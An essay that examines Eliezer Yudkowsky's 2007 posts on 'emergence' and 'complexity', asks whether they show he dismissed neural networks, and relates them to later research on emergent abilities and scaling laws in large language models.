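# Yudkowsky's "The Futility of Emergence" and the claim that he dismissed neural networks

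## What the two 2007 posts say

In two short blog posts from August 2007, *The Futility of Emergence* and *Say Not "Complexity"*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that calling intelligence "emergent" or "complex" explains nothing about it. Critics now cite the posts as proof that Yudkowsky and the community around him had dismissed neural networks, which later became the most successful method in AI. His defenders reply that he was attacking bad arguments for neural networks, not the networks themselves.

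### Background

In 2007 Yudkowsky was a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped found in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, and especially on how to make it safe. According to LessWrong's *RAZ Glossary*, a reader-compiled guide to his vocabulary, he coined the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for AGI that is both safe and useful.

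The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, where the economist Robin Hanson was the other leading writer. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a post a day. Some readers took up the blog's project of using probability theory and the psychology of bias to think more clearly. They came to call themselves rationalists, and from 2009 they had their own site, LessWrong. They call Yudkowsky's posts from those years the Sequences, and many people now read them in a later, edited book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

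A neural network is a program made of many connected units with adjustable numerical weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to further units. A training procedure sets the weights using examples a programmer supplies, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The standard procedure, backpropagation, computes how each weight affects the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. Connectionism is the school of AI that builds on such networks. The older school, symbolic AI (also GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI"), builds on hand-written symbols and logical rules, such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z". Deep learning is the training of large networks with many layers of units, and it came to dominate AI only in the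 2010s, some years after the posts.

In a symbolic program, one can usually point to the rule that led to a given conclusion, but a trained network's ability to tell cats from dogs comes from a great many weights acting together, none of which has much to do with cats. "Emergence" means the arising of large-scale behaviour from the interaction of many small parts, so it is a natural word for what a network does. Yudkowsky's complaint about the word could therefore later look like a complaint about neural networks.

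### The complaint about "emergence"

Yudkowsky posted *The Futility of Emergence* on 26 August 2007, according to LessWrong's rerun of the post. It followed a post on what he called mysterious answers, words that feel like explanations but don't help the listener predict anything new. One of his stock examples was phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. Another was the special life force that vitalists used to explain living things, which the philosopher Henri Bergson named *élan vital* in 1907. Yudkowsky admitted that both ideas are easy to criticize in hindsight, so he offered emergence as a current idea with the same flaw.

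He began with the definition, under which a phenomenon is emergent whenever high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. By that definition, everything larger than a single quark is emergent. He asked readers to imagine pointing to a market crash and saying "It's not a quark!" The statement is true, but nobody would take it for an explanation. It is equally true of a market boom, or of a market in which nothing happens all year, so knowing it doesn't help anyone predict which will happen.

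Yudkowsky distinguished the noun "emergence" from the verb "emerges", so his objection did not extend to all talk of large things arising from small ones. He accepted "X emerges from Y" where Y is a specific, detailed model with moving parts. Gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity lets a physicist calculate how. Chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics models. In each case the verb introduces a model that explains the phenomenon and can be judged on its merits. Saying only that gravity is explained by "arisence", or that chemistry is an "arising phenomenon", provides no such model. Yudkowsky thought that people commonly used "emergence" this way, as an explanation in its own right, and that "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" was the usual example.

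Yudkowsky offered two tests for sentences that use the word "emergent". The first is to delete the word and check whether the meaning changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". Yudkowsky saw no change in meaning, though some readers did. The second test is to replace "emergent" with "magical". "Human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing" sounds absurd, but someone who believed it would expect exactly the same behaviour from human minds as someone who believed the original.

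He also ran the deletion test on an ant colony, and added a claim of the kind he would accept, that we can predict some aspects of a colony's behaviour from models containing only individual ants, with no variables for the colony as a whole. This claim describes emergence without using the word, and somebody could check it by building the model and comparing it with a colony.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that being told intelligence is emergent does not change what you predict about real minds, even though you feel that you have learned a fact. "Your curiosity feels sated, but it has not been fed," he wrote. In his view, the hypothesis has no internal parts to manipulate and leaves the phenomenon as mysterious as before. He called emergence "the junk food of curiosity," compared its popularity with that of magic in earlier times, and accused the people who offer it as an explanation of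 taking pride in their ignorance of the internals. He named none of these people, and his evidence that the misuse was common was that he had lost track of how often he had heard it, so readers cannot check whether connectionists were among them.

### Marcello and the Rubik's Cube

The second post, *Say Not "Complexity"*, followed three days later, on 29 August (MinibearRex, 2011). It opens with a story from soon after Yudkowsky met Marcello, a young man who competed at the national level in mathematics and computing olympiads and later worked with him for a year on AI theory. To test whether Marcello could think about AI, Yudkowsky asked him how a machine might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube.

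A programmer can simply write a known solution into the machine, and Yudkowsky set that aside as trivial. He wanted to know how an AI could work out the laws of the cube for itself. In particular, how would it invent the idea of an "operator" or "macro", a fixed sequence of turns with a known overall effect, which he regarded as the key to the puzzle? (A typical one moves a few pieces and leaves the rest where they were.)

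Marcello started to say that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity". When Marcello asked why, Yudkowsky answered that complexity should never be a goal in itself, because although a particular algorithm may bring some with it, complexity for its own sake only makes things harder. Marcello insisted that "there's got to be some amount of complexity that does it."

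Any program that works out the cube has some amount of complexity, so that reply is true in a sense, which makes it tempting. But vastly more programs have the same amount of complexity and do not work out the cube, so knowing the amount would not tell a programmer what to write.

Yudkowsky explained in the post that when he objected, he had been thinking of the many people he had heard predict that the Internet would "wake up" and become an AI once it was "sufficiently complex". That idea had circulated since at least the early 1990s. Its proponents expected a mind to appear because the network was large and intricate, and they did not propose a method of building or training anything.

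What finally moved Marcello was a piece of jargon. Yudkowsky asked whether he had read Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an earlier essay on probability, and Marcello had. Then, Yudkowsky told him, saying "complexity" "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". Marcello saw at once that the same went for "emergence", and said that he would now have to think about how the thing might actually happen. Yudkowsky decided that he might be teachable. (The story is Yudkowsky's own recollection, and he comes out of it rather well.)

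### What it means to concentrate probability mass

Probability mass is the total belief that a hypothesis spreads over the possible outcomes. In the essay, Yudkowsky compared it to a lump of clay that never grows, so putting more on one outcome means taking some from another.

Take an experiment with ten possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 10. Under hypothesis A each outcome has a probability of 10%. Under hypothesis B outcome 4 has a probability of 70%, and the remaining 30% is spread evenly over the other nine, about 3.3% each. Now run the experiment and suppose that outcome 4 occurs. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

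70% ÷ 10% = 7

The result favours B over A by 7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give B a probability of 87.5%. Any other outcome would have favoured A by 3 to 1 (10% to 3.3%), so B was the riskier hypothesis. Hypothesis A is also what someone who knew nothing about the experiment would say, and Yudkowsky put "complexity" in the same category. An AI that solves the cube in thirty turns is complex, and so is one that twists the faces at random forever. Because "complexity" fits both equally well, observing either one gives it no support.

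The essay has a similar example in which the losing hypothesis is merely vague. An experiment yields a whole number from 0 to 99. One theory assigns a 90% probability to 51. Another assigns 90% to "a number in the 50s", which comes to 9% for each of the ten numbers in that range. The result is 51. Both theories' 90% predictions came true, but the result favours the precise theory by 10 to 1. Giving the vague theory 90% for every number in the fifties would make its probabilities add up to 900%.

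Yudkowsky also accounted for the number of theories of each kind. There are a hundred precise theories of this sort, one for each number, and only ten vague ones. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, each precise theory starts out a tenth as probable as each vague one. A first result of 51 therefore only makes the precise theory as probable as the vague one, and it takes a second 51 to put the precise theory ahead by 10 to 1.

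Yudkowsky argued that people go wrong because they instead judge an explanation by how well it seems to fit after the event, and a feeling of fit, unlike clay, is in unlimited supply. He illustrated this with a fable about physics students whose teacher shows them a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The teacher asks them to write down why, and some guess at air currents and others at odd patterns of metal in the plate. In fact, the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. None of the students would have predicted a cool near side, but once they had felt it they all offered explanations, and none wrote that it seemed impossible.

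Later in the same essay Yudkowsky conceded that his standard, taken strictly, was too high. Nineteenth-century evolutionary theory made no quantitative predictions and had no known mechanism of inheritance. Physicists of the time, with far more exact models, calculated that the Sun could not have burned long enough for natural selection to have produced existing life. The biologists were right, and the physicists were wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions. A theory that makes only rough predictions can still do much better than ignorance if those predictions keep coming true. So a defender of "emergence" would only have to show that the word narrows what to expect to some real degree, and Yudkowsky claimed that it doesn't narrow it at all.

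### Legitimate uses, and "magic"

In the second post he defended some uses of the word "complexity", pointing out that it has exact mathematical senses. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern. Vapnik-Chervonenkis complexity measures how wide a range of patterns a learning method can fit. He also thought the everyday sense was useful for judging whether a hypothesis is too complicated for the evidence, or for simplifying a design. In a later post, *Complexity and Intelligence*, he blamed the trouble on the picture the everyday word calls up, a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears, so impressive that it seems able to account for anything.

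Marcello's mistake, then, was what Yudkowsky called a "skip-over", in which a person reaches a part of the problem that he does not understand, gives a word as its cause, and carries on without noticing the gap. Because this happens faster than deliberate thought, Yudkowsky believed that people have to train themselves to catch it. He also thought that some had reasons not to try. A researcher gets more credit for a seemingly complete model with some "emergent phenomena" than for one with a part labelled "I got no clue how this part works". The founder of an AI company who admits to such a gap may have to admit that he does not know how to build an AI.

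His own remedy, which he and Marcello adopted in their work, was to write "X magically does Y" whenever they came to something they did not understand, which was often. A few days earlier he had used "magical" to embarrass people who say "emergent", and he recommended it here for much the same reason. Nobody mistakes "magic" for an explanation of how a program works, so writing it down was a reminder that there was still work to do. He granted that, with this way of working, the parts one manages to explain sometimes turn out to be the parts that do not matter.

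### Neural networks in the two posts

Neither post mentions artificial neural networks, backpropagation or connectionism. The closest reference is the phrase "neurons firing" in the test sentence, which refers to neurons in human brains. Yudkowsky did criticise people in AI, writing that anyone could join a discussion of AGI and watch the participants skip over what they did not understand. But he did not name any method they favoured or predict in either post that any method would fail.

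*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the essay that Marcello had read, briefly mentions artificial neural networks. In a side note, Yudkowsky made fun of AI researchers who find that an algorithm works better with noise added and then praise the creative powers of chaos. His example was a company, Imagination Engines, which by his account sold "wounded and dying neural nets". He was criticizing the enthusiasm for noise. If randomness reliably improves an algorithm, he reasoned, some part of the algorithm must have been doing worse than random. His opinion of neural networks in general has to be sought in other things he wrote in 2007 and 2008.

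## Whether calling something emergent explains anything

Yudkowsky's argument about the word "emergence" can be judged separately from his beliefs about neural networks. Commenters on the post offered cases where the word does narrow what people should expect.

### What the word rules out

Many of them replied that they had never considered "emergent" an explanation. They used it to describe a class of explanations in which order arises from the bottom up with nobody in charge, which ruled out design or central control. For example, people once thought that the queen ran a bee colony, and someone who hears that the colony's behaviour is emergent learns that she doesn't. Prices in a free market are also emergent in this sense, unlike prices set by a planning office.

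This is a good objection, and it refutes the claim that the word never conveys information. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a queen was in command now has to shift that probability to other explanations. But how much they learn depends on what they believed before. Hardly anyone discussing AI in 2007 thought that one neuron controlled the rest, so they learned very little from hearing intelligence called emergent. "Decentralised" would also have made the same point more clearly.

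Another reader used "emergent" to answer a bad argument. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program cannot by itself make a computer understand Chinese. The reader imagined a follower of Searle reasoning that a collection of logic gates can't understand Chinese because no single gate does. "Emergent" is a fair answer, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. But it only removes an objection to the claim that the machine understands Chinese, and in the reader's dialogue the programmer then offers to explain the code.

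### Properties that the parts lack

A third reader asked whether superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry current without resistance, wasn't a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that non-superconductivity was emergent too, which was the problem, as it had been with market crashes and booms. A commenter called Perplexed replied that Yudkowsky was mistaken, because a lump of ordinary metal consists of smaller lumps that don't superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

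Whether Perplexed's distinction holds depends on what the parts are. If they are smaller lumps, superconductivity isn't emergent either, because each half of a superconductor still superconducts. If they are single atoms, ordinary conduction is also a property that only the whole has, since no current flows through one atom in the relevant sense. The distinction survives only if the parts are atoms and "non-superconductivity" means the mere lack of superconductivity, not the ordinary conduction of copper. Even then, the distinction would have been of little use to physicists, who discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no good theory of it until 1957. During those 46 years, they could have correctly called superconductivity emergent without learning which metals superconduct or how cold they have to be.

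In *The Reality of Emergence*, written ten years after Yudkowsky's post, DragonGod (2017) tried to turn the same idea into a prediction. DragonGod defined a property of a system as emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and the parts do not have it to any degree. "Consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" then predicts that no single neuron is even slightly conscious, and finding a slightly conscious neuron would refute it. Mass and size would not count as emergent, because elementary particles already have them, so the word no longer covers everything larger than a quark. DragonGod compared it to calling an algorithm "recursive", from which a programmer learns something about how it works before seeing the code.

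A commenter, gjm, replied that the definition still includes most of what it was meant to exclude. Having mass is not emergent, but having a mass above one kilogram is, since a human brain has it and no neuron does. A house's being fit to live in is also emergent. If the definition covers those cases, then calling consciousness emergent only says that the brain is conscious and its neurons aren't, which people already knew. Some definitions add that the property must be radically new, but "radically new" is about as vague as "emergent".

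DragonGod makes a real prediction, but it is about neurons, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that we learn nothing new about how minds behave by calling them emergent. The comparison with "recursive" also makes "emergent" seem more informative than it is. A programmer who knows that a procedure is recursive knows that it calls itself and can look for the condition that stops it, whereas "emergent" means only that the parts interact, without specifying how.

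### One word with several meanings

The programmer Eric Raymond offered a different definition. He said that calling intelligence emergent signals a belief that it cannot be explained solely in terms of neurons or subsystems of neurons. Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that many people had told him the word had a useful meaning, and that the meaning was different every time.

DragonGod insisted that Raymond's definition was the same as DragonGod's own, but the commenter philh doubted it. A mechanical clock shows that philh was right. No single gear tells the time, so timekeeping is emergent on DragonGod's definition. But the gears, the spring and the way they mesh are enough on their own to explain timekeeping completely, so it is not emergent on Raymond's. An ant colony, a common example of emergence, also fails Raymond's test whenever a model containing only ants predicts the colony's behaviour.

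Philosophers similarly distinguish weak emergence, where a whole has a property that its parts lack but that follows from how they interact, from strong emergence, where the property can't be derived from the parts even in principle. Weak emergence is uncontroversial and found almost everywhere. Strong emergence would be a major discovery about intelligence, and Raymond's definition asserts it without giving evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls emergence "a notorious philosophical term of art" and describes the words used to define it as slippery too.

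A term can still be useful when people disagree about its definition. People also disagree about what "intelligence" and "cause" mean, and Yudkowsky kept using both words. But speakers can mislead their audience if they don't say which sense of "emergent" they mean, because the audience may hear the exciting strong claim when the speaker is prepared to defend only the weak one.

### Whether he chose weak opponents

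Perplexed had also told Yudkowsky that he was "tilting at windmills", because hardly anyone outside philosophy used the word as an explanation. Readers on LessWrong made the same charge again in 2025, pointing out that he had quoted Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his day, when criticizing vitalism but had quoted nobody when criticizing emergence. One of them proposed a version of the idea meant to avoid his criticism, in which friction disturbs a stable system until it settles into a new order that further systems can build on. For instance, slime moulds and the engineers of the Tokyo railway arrived at similar networks, so what we know about one might suggest questions about the other.

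Someone else searched for the phrase "the power of emergence" to find the missing opponents. The first page of results included an interview with Steven Johnson, author of a popular book on the subject, who said that "Emergence is something magical that happens in certain systems". Others objected that Johnson was obviously speaking figuratively and had gone on to describe how ants manage without a leader. They added that anyone who searches the internet for silly statements will find some.

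The charge weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the misuse was common, which he supported only with his own recollection. It does less damage to his argument, because a bare label is equally uninformative whoever uses it. The better definitions show that a careful writer can give the word content, but not that people who said "intelligence is emergent" had done so. Research on language models is a fairer test, because well-known scientists in that field have put "emergent" in the titles of papers that define the term and present data.

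### "Emergent abilities" in language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google later got above chance with a similar design by training a much larger model, with 540 billion parameters.

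Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of smaller models. They did not offer this as an explanation, and wrote that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities appear as they do. Their "emergent" therefore marks something still to be explained, rather like the "magically" that Yudkowsky and Marcello wrote in their own designs. Several of Yudkowsky's readers had defended the word "emergent" on these grounds, and in this case its use did prompt further research.

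Wei and colleagues themselves raised one possible explanation, that a test which gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. For example, if a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
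|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A researcher who looked only at the middle column would see almost no change for a long time and then a leap, even though the last column shows the same models improving steadily.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the reported suddenness arose this way. They had GPT-3 family models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear abruptly when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models were right more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect.

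They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the second rule with one that accounts for the probability the model gave each option. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small image networks. The networks got steadily better at reconstructing photographs, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

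Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models have no emergent abilities, and some jumps still appear when the scoring is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large sets of exam questions starts to improve only once a model's general error in predicting text drops below a certain level, even on the smoother measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models for addition from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters on a continuous measure as well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size got 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the score would be 8.5, too low to count as emergent, though most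 people would call the last step a jump. As of October 2026, the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

So the scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. The way researchers made progress is relevant to the 2007 argument. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a mechanism, predicted what would happen if they changed the scoring or added questions, and tested the predictions. Nobody could have derived those predictions from the word "emergent", which had been used for at least two different things, an effect of the scoring and an abrupt change in what a model can do.

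### A stricter definition

Complex-systems scientists also object to this use of the word. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a sudden or surprising improvement is not evidence of emergence, and that emergence need not be sudden. They say it requires a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behavior. Their main example is water, whose flow an engineer can predict from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules.

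They list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold before anyone uses the word:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system reorganises abruptly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them;
- it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
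- what it learns on one task carries over to different ones.

Emergence is harder to establish in a language model than in water. Water molecules follow simple rules that nobody chose to produce the result, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network using an enormous amount of human writing. If training has in effect programmed an ability in, Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to call it emergent. They want researchers to look inside the network for the simpler description, since test scores alone cannot show that one exists. They offer as a possible example a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal representation of the board. They consider even that evidence incomplete, because later work suggested that the network might be using many separate rules of thumb.

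This is a better defence of the word than any that Yudkowsky's readers gave him, because it answers his complaint that everything larger than a quark is emergent. Water has a short description that predicts its behaviour, and plenty of large things may not. Yudkowsky wanted to see the colony's behaviour predicted from individual ants, whereas Krakauer and colleagues want variables that let us ignore individual ants. But both ask for a testable model, and "intelligence is emergent" on its own doesn't provide one.

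### Scaling laws

Researchers do have a formula for one effect of size. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text: the less probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. A scaling law describes how loss falls as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues used a simple version:

L(N) = (N ÷ c)^α

Here L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Because α is negative, the loss falls as N rises. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

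In an invented family of models, the loss on an arithmetic task is 0.89 with one billion parameters and 0.446 with ten billion. These two measurements give an α of about −0.3, so every tenfold increase in size halves the loss. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of about 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 for each token (e to the power −0.22) and 11% for a ten-token answer. The two smaller models would get about 0.01% and 1% of such answers right, and anyone looking only at those scores might have concluded that the family couldn't do arithmetic. A researcher could have used the formula to predict the 11% before anybody trained the larger model. The claim that "abilities emerge with scale" would fit a score of 0% or 90% just as well as 11%.

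The scaling law therefore meets the 2007 essay's standard of concentrating probability mass, while the bare statement about emergence does not. Because the law makes definite predictions, results can also contradict it. A formula that counts only parameters, like the one above, predicts that the larger of two models will have the lower loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher and used a similar amount of training computation, as Wei and colleagues note. Yet Chinchilla predicted text better, because DeepMind had trained it on far more data. A formula that covers both models therefore needs a term for the amount of data. No pair of losses could have contradicted the claim that abilities emerge with scale.

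Yudkowsky also asked for a model with moving parts. A scaling law meets this requirement less well because it is a curve fitted to measurements and doesn't explain why the loss falls at that rate or which abilities come with a given loss. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. They did suggest one mechanism. On tasks that take several steps of reasoning, a network may need at least about as many layers as there are steps, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Yudkowsky meant the verb "emerges from" to introduce this sort of statement, and a researcher can test this one by training shallow and deep networks on the same task.

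## The case that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks

Nobody had scaling laws for language models in 2007. Researchers who made their networks bigger over the following decade could not fully explain why this would work, but it did. Yudkowsky's critics argue that he advised against such attempts in his posts, and that in some posts he predicted they would fail.

### From "complexity" to scaling

The emergence posts support this charge only indirectly. Marcello had supposed that some amount of complexity would let a machine work out the Rubik's Cube, and Yudkowsky treated this as a beginner's mistake. But if "complexity" is replaced with "parameters, data and computing power", Marcello's sentence roughly describes the plan behind today's language models. The people who trained GPT-3 could not have said beforehand how it would add three-digit numbers. A researcher who refused to go on until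 he knew how such an ability might arise would have missed the most successful method in the history of AI.

This is a fair criticism of the advice, but it shows little about what Yudkowsky expected of neural networks. Besides "complexity", the people who scaled them up had a network design, a measure of the network's error and a training procedure that reduced it. A huge network is useless without these, and Marcello had mentioned none of them.

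It also wasn't obvious at the time that bigger networks would be better. A reader of Yudkowsky's November 2007 post *Artificial Addition* pointed out that, according to Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory, a learning method flexible enough to fit almost any pattern should do badly on new examples. The reader estimated that the brain has about a trillion connections, which should make it far too flexible, yet it learns well. The reader guessed that this might be because the brain randomly changes the strength of its connections. Another reader later replied that engineers had by then trained networks with millions of weights, using methods such as DropConnect, which switches off randomly chosen connections during training.

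Jacob Cannell, one of the critics who have signed their names, linked to the emergence post in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023). Cannell claims extensive knowledge of neuroscience, deep learning and the graphics chips that networks run on, and much of the disagreement is about brains. Cannell says Yudkowsky assumes that the brain is inefficient hardware and that its software is a tangled mess. Someone who believes this has little reason to imitate the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, another LessWrong post, instead describes a brain that relies on general-purpose learning rather than many specialised modules shaped by evolution. On that view, a large trained network is a natural route to AGI, and there was a reason to bet on scale.

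### An ageing revolution

Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks directly in *The "Outside the Box" Box*, a post of 12 October 2007 about people who try to be original and all end up with the same ideas. It built on his *Cached Thoughts*, about opinions that people repeat from memory without thinking them through, and neural networks were his example from AI. He wrote that anyone outside the field who is asked for a revolutionary idea will say that logical AI has failed and that we need neural networks, which work just like the brain. People had been saying this for three decades, he wrote, adding, "Still no general intelligence." He also compared the idea to an ageing hippie.

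Here he was rejecting the argument that neural networks were a good idea because they were new. Novelty doesn't make an idea good, and neural networks weren't new anyway. He made no prediction, and the failure to produce general intelligence counted equally against every other approach. Still, the passage makes clear that he didn't expect much of neural networks.

One reader objected that networks were already succeeding in many fields, and that the absence of human-level AI was no argument against them. A later reader wrote that the introduction had "aged very very poorly" and blamed the post for Yudkowsky's failure to foresee AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Someone else replied that the neural networks people were praising in 2007 had not produced AlphaGo, and that the hard part was mostly finding the right design and buying enough fast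 computers to train it. But they admitted that if the stale wisdom of 2007 had been "we need faster computers", it would have looked pretty good. Yudkowsky had also made fun of that idea, a few weeks after the post.

### "Artificial Addition"

In *Artificial Addition*, posted on 20 November 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people can add but have no idea how they do it, much as with seeing. Their calculators are tables of facts that experts type in by hand. Entering two hundred plus two hundred returns an error, because the table stops at one hundred. The best experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

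A dozen people then argue about what to do. One wants a machine that understands natural language, so that it can learn sums from the Web. Another wants a bottom-up approach that will make arithmetic emerge. A third blames a lack of computing power and uses Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to predict that calculators will match the brain on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Someone else says neural networks are just like the brain, and that you can train them to do things "without knowing how they do them".

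Addition is easy once you understand it. Anyone who knows how to carry a digit can build a machine that adds numbers of any size, but all twelve people are looking for a way to avoid learning how addition works, or for a reason to give up. Yudkowsky himself applied the lesson to AI, writing that people who call intelligence emergent or unknowable are failing to admit that they lack an insight they could have.

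His real example was the computer scientist Judea Pearl. When a burglar alarm rings, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Researchers had invented dozens of special logics for such cases and kept patching them. Pearl instead used graphical models, which represent how events make each other more or less likely. With them he could explain why ordinary logic was unsuited to these cases and handle them all with one method.

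Yudkowsky had been arguing about method up to this point, but he ended with a forecast. He wrote that clever ideas for getting around one's ignorance somehow never work, and gave the example of a machine that reads natural language and downloads millions of arithmetical facts from the Internet. He said that people who try such things are shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

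That sentence applies to every scheme in the parable, including neural networks, and it is the clearest forecast of failure in any of these posts. The forecast was wrong, because GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers from text, much of it from the Web, and the people who trained it did not know how it added them. The plan that Yudkowsky had mocked worked even for addition, the literal task in his parable, although a pocket calculator remained far more reliable.

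The comparison with a blindfolded archer leaves out feedback, which is what makes training work. An archer who is told after every shot how far the arrow missed by and on which side can learn to hit the target without ever seeing it, and backpropagation supplies this kind of correction. One reader of the post thought that even shooting at random was better than not shooting. Another answered that AGI was like the apple William Tell had to shoot, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. That danger is a good reason not to shoot, but it isn't evidence that the arrow will miss.

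A more recent commenter thought that the speech about neural networks only "sort of anti-predicts" deep learning. Simply enlarging networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer had not worked well, and researchers had to find better designs, mostly for principled reasons. They also learned something about vision from the success of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. But the commenter still thought Yudkowsky should lose some credit on games and language, because the best systems there take a general design and scale it up massively, without anyone needing to learn much about games or language. This seems about right. Researchers did need to understand how to train networks, but they didn't first have to work out what intelligence is.

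### Brains and birds

In June 2008, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky imagined a man who has built a massively parallel, complicated network, "just like the human brain", and waits for intelligence to emerge from it. "And nothing happens," Yudkowsky wrote. "Why should it?"

Yudkowsky was doubtful partly because, he said, artificial neurons resemble real ones about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and earthworms have neurons too. His main reason was that two things that share one property need not share another, and he called the hope that they will "science by voodoo doll". A computer chip, he argued, adds because its designer understood addition, and it would add just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

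This is sound as a rejection of an argument, but Yudkowsky went further in two places. He wrote that one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope that it walks as make it a neural network and "expect it to think", unless the network is as similar to human brains as they are to one another. He also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to brains, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. A reader asked whether anyone then working on AI could pass this test. The people who trained GPT-3 probably could not have passed it either, and the progress of language models since then counts heavily against this second claim.

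Some readers complained that no AI researcher held the view he was attacking. Yudkowsky replied by naming Artificial Development, a project that had received millions of dollars, and said that "neurovoodoo" had been popular in the 1980s. He added that he had nothing but respect for people who understood that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce error, was "not magic" and was good for some things but not others. He was praising it as a useful tool with limits, which is a much weaker view than expecting it to lead to AGI.

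Robin Hanson objected that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may look causal to someone who understands abstractions the first person doesn't. He was defending his own economic forecasts, but the objection also applies to neural networks. Brains and artificial networks both learn by changing the strength of many connections, and that resemblance may have been deeper than Yudkowsky thought.

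In November 2008 he returned to the subject in "Failure By Analogy". He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation shares nothing with biology except "the spiderwebby look". He suggested that brains may owe their performance to long natural selection, and consist of neurons only because evolution had no better material. He then described someone who plans to count the signals that pass between neurons each second, buy a supercomputer that does as many operations, and wait for intelligence to emerge. When Yudkowsky asks him to explain, without mentioning the brain, how he knows that 10¹⁷ operations per second is the right amount, he has no answer. The Wright brothers, by contrast, could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird how a wing pushes air downward and creates lift.

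This dialogue rejects the man's argument but contains no forecast, and he could still turn out to be right without good reasons. Critics think he was more or less right. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who also reasoned from the computing power of the brain, wrote in 1988 of "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028, three years before the date in Yudkowsky's joke about Moore's law. Several people discussing the 2007 posts thought Moravec's forecast had held up better than most. The man in the dialogue also does better than Marcello by Yudkowsky's own standard. He can't say how intelligence will arise, but his definite number of operations concentrates probability mass, which "complexity" does not, and anyone with a large enough computer can test his claim.

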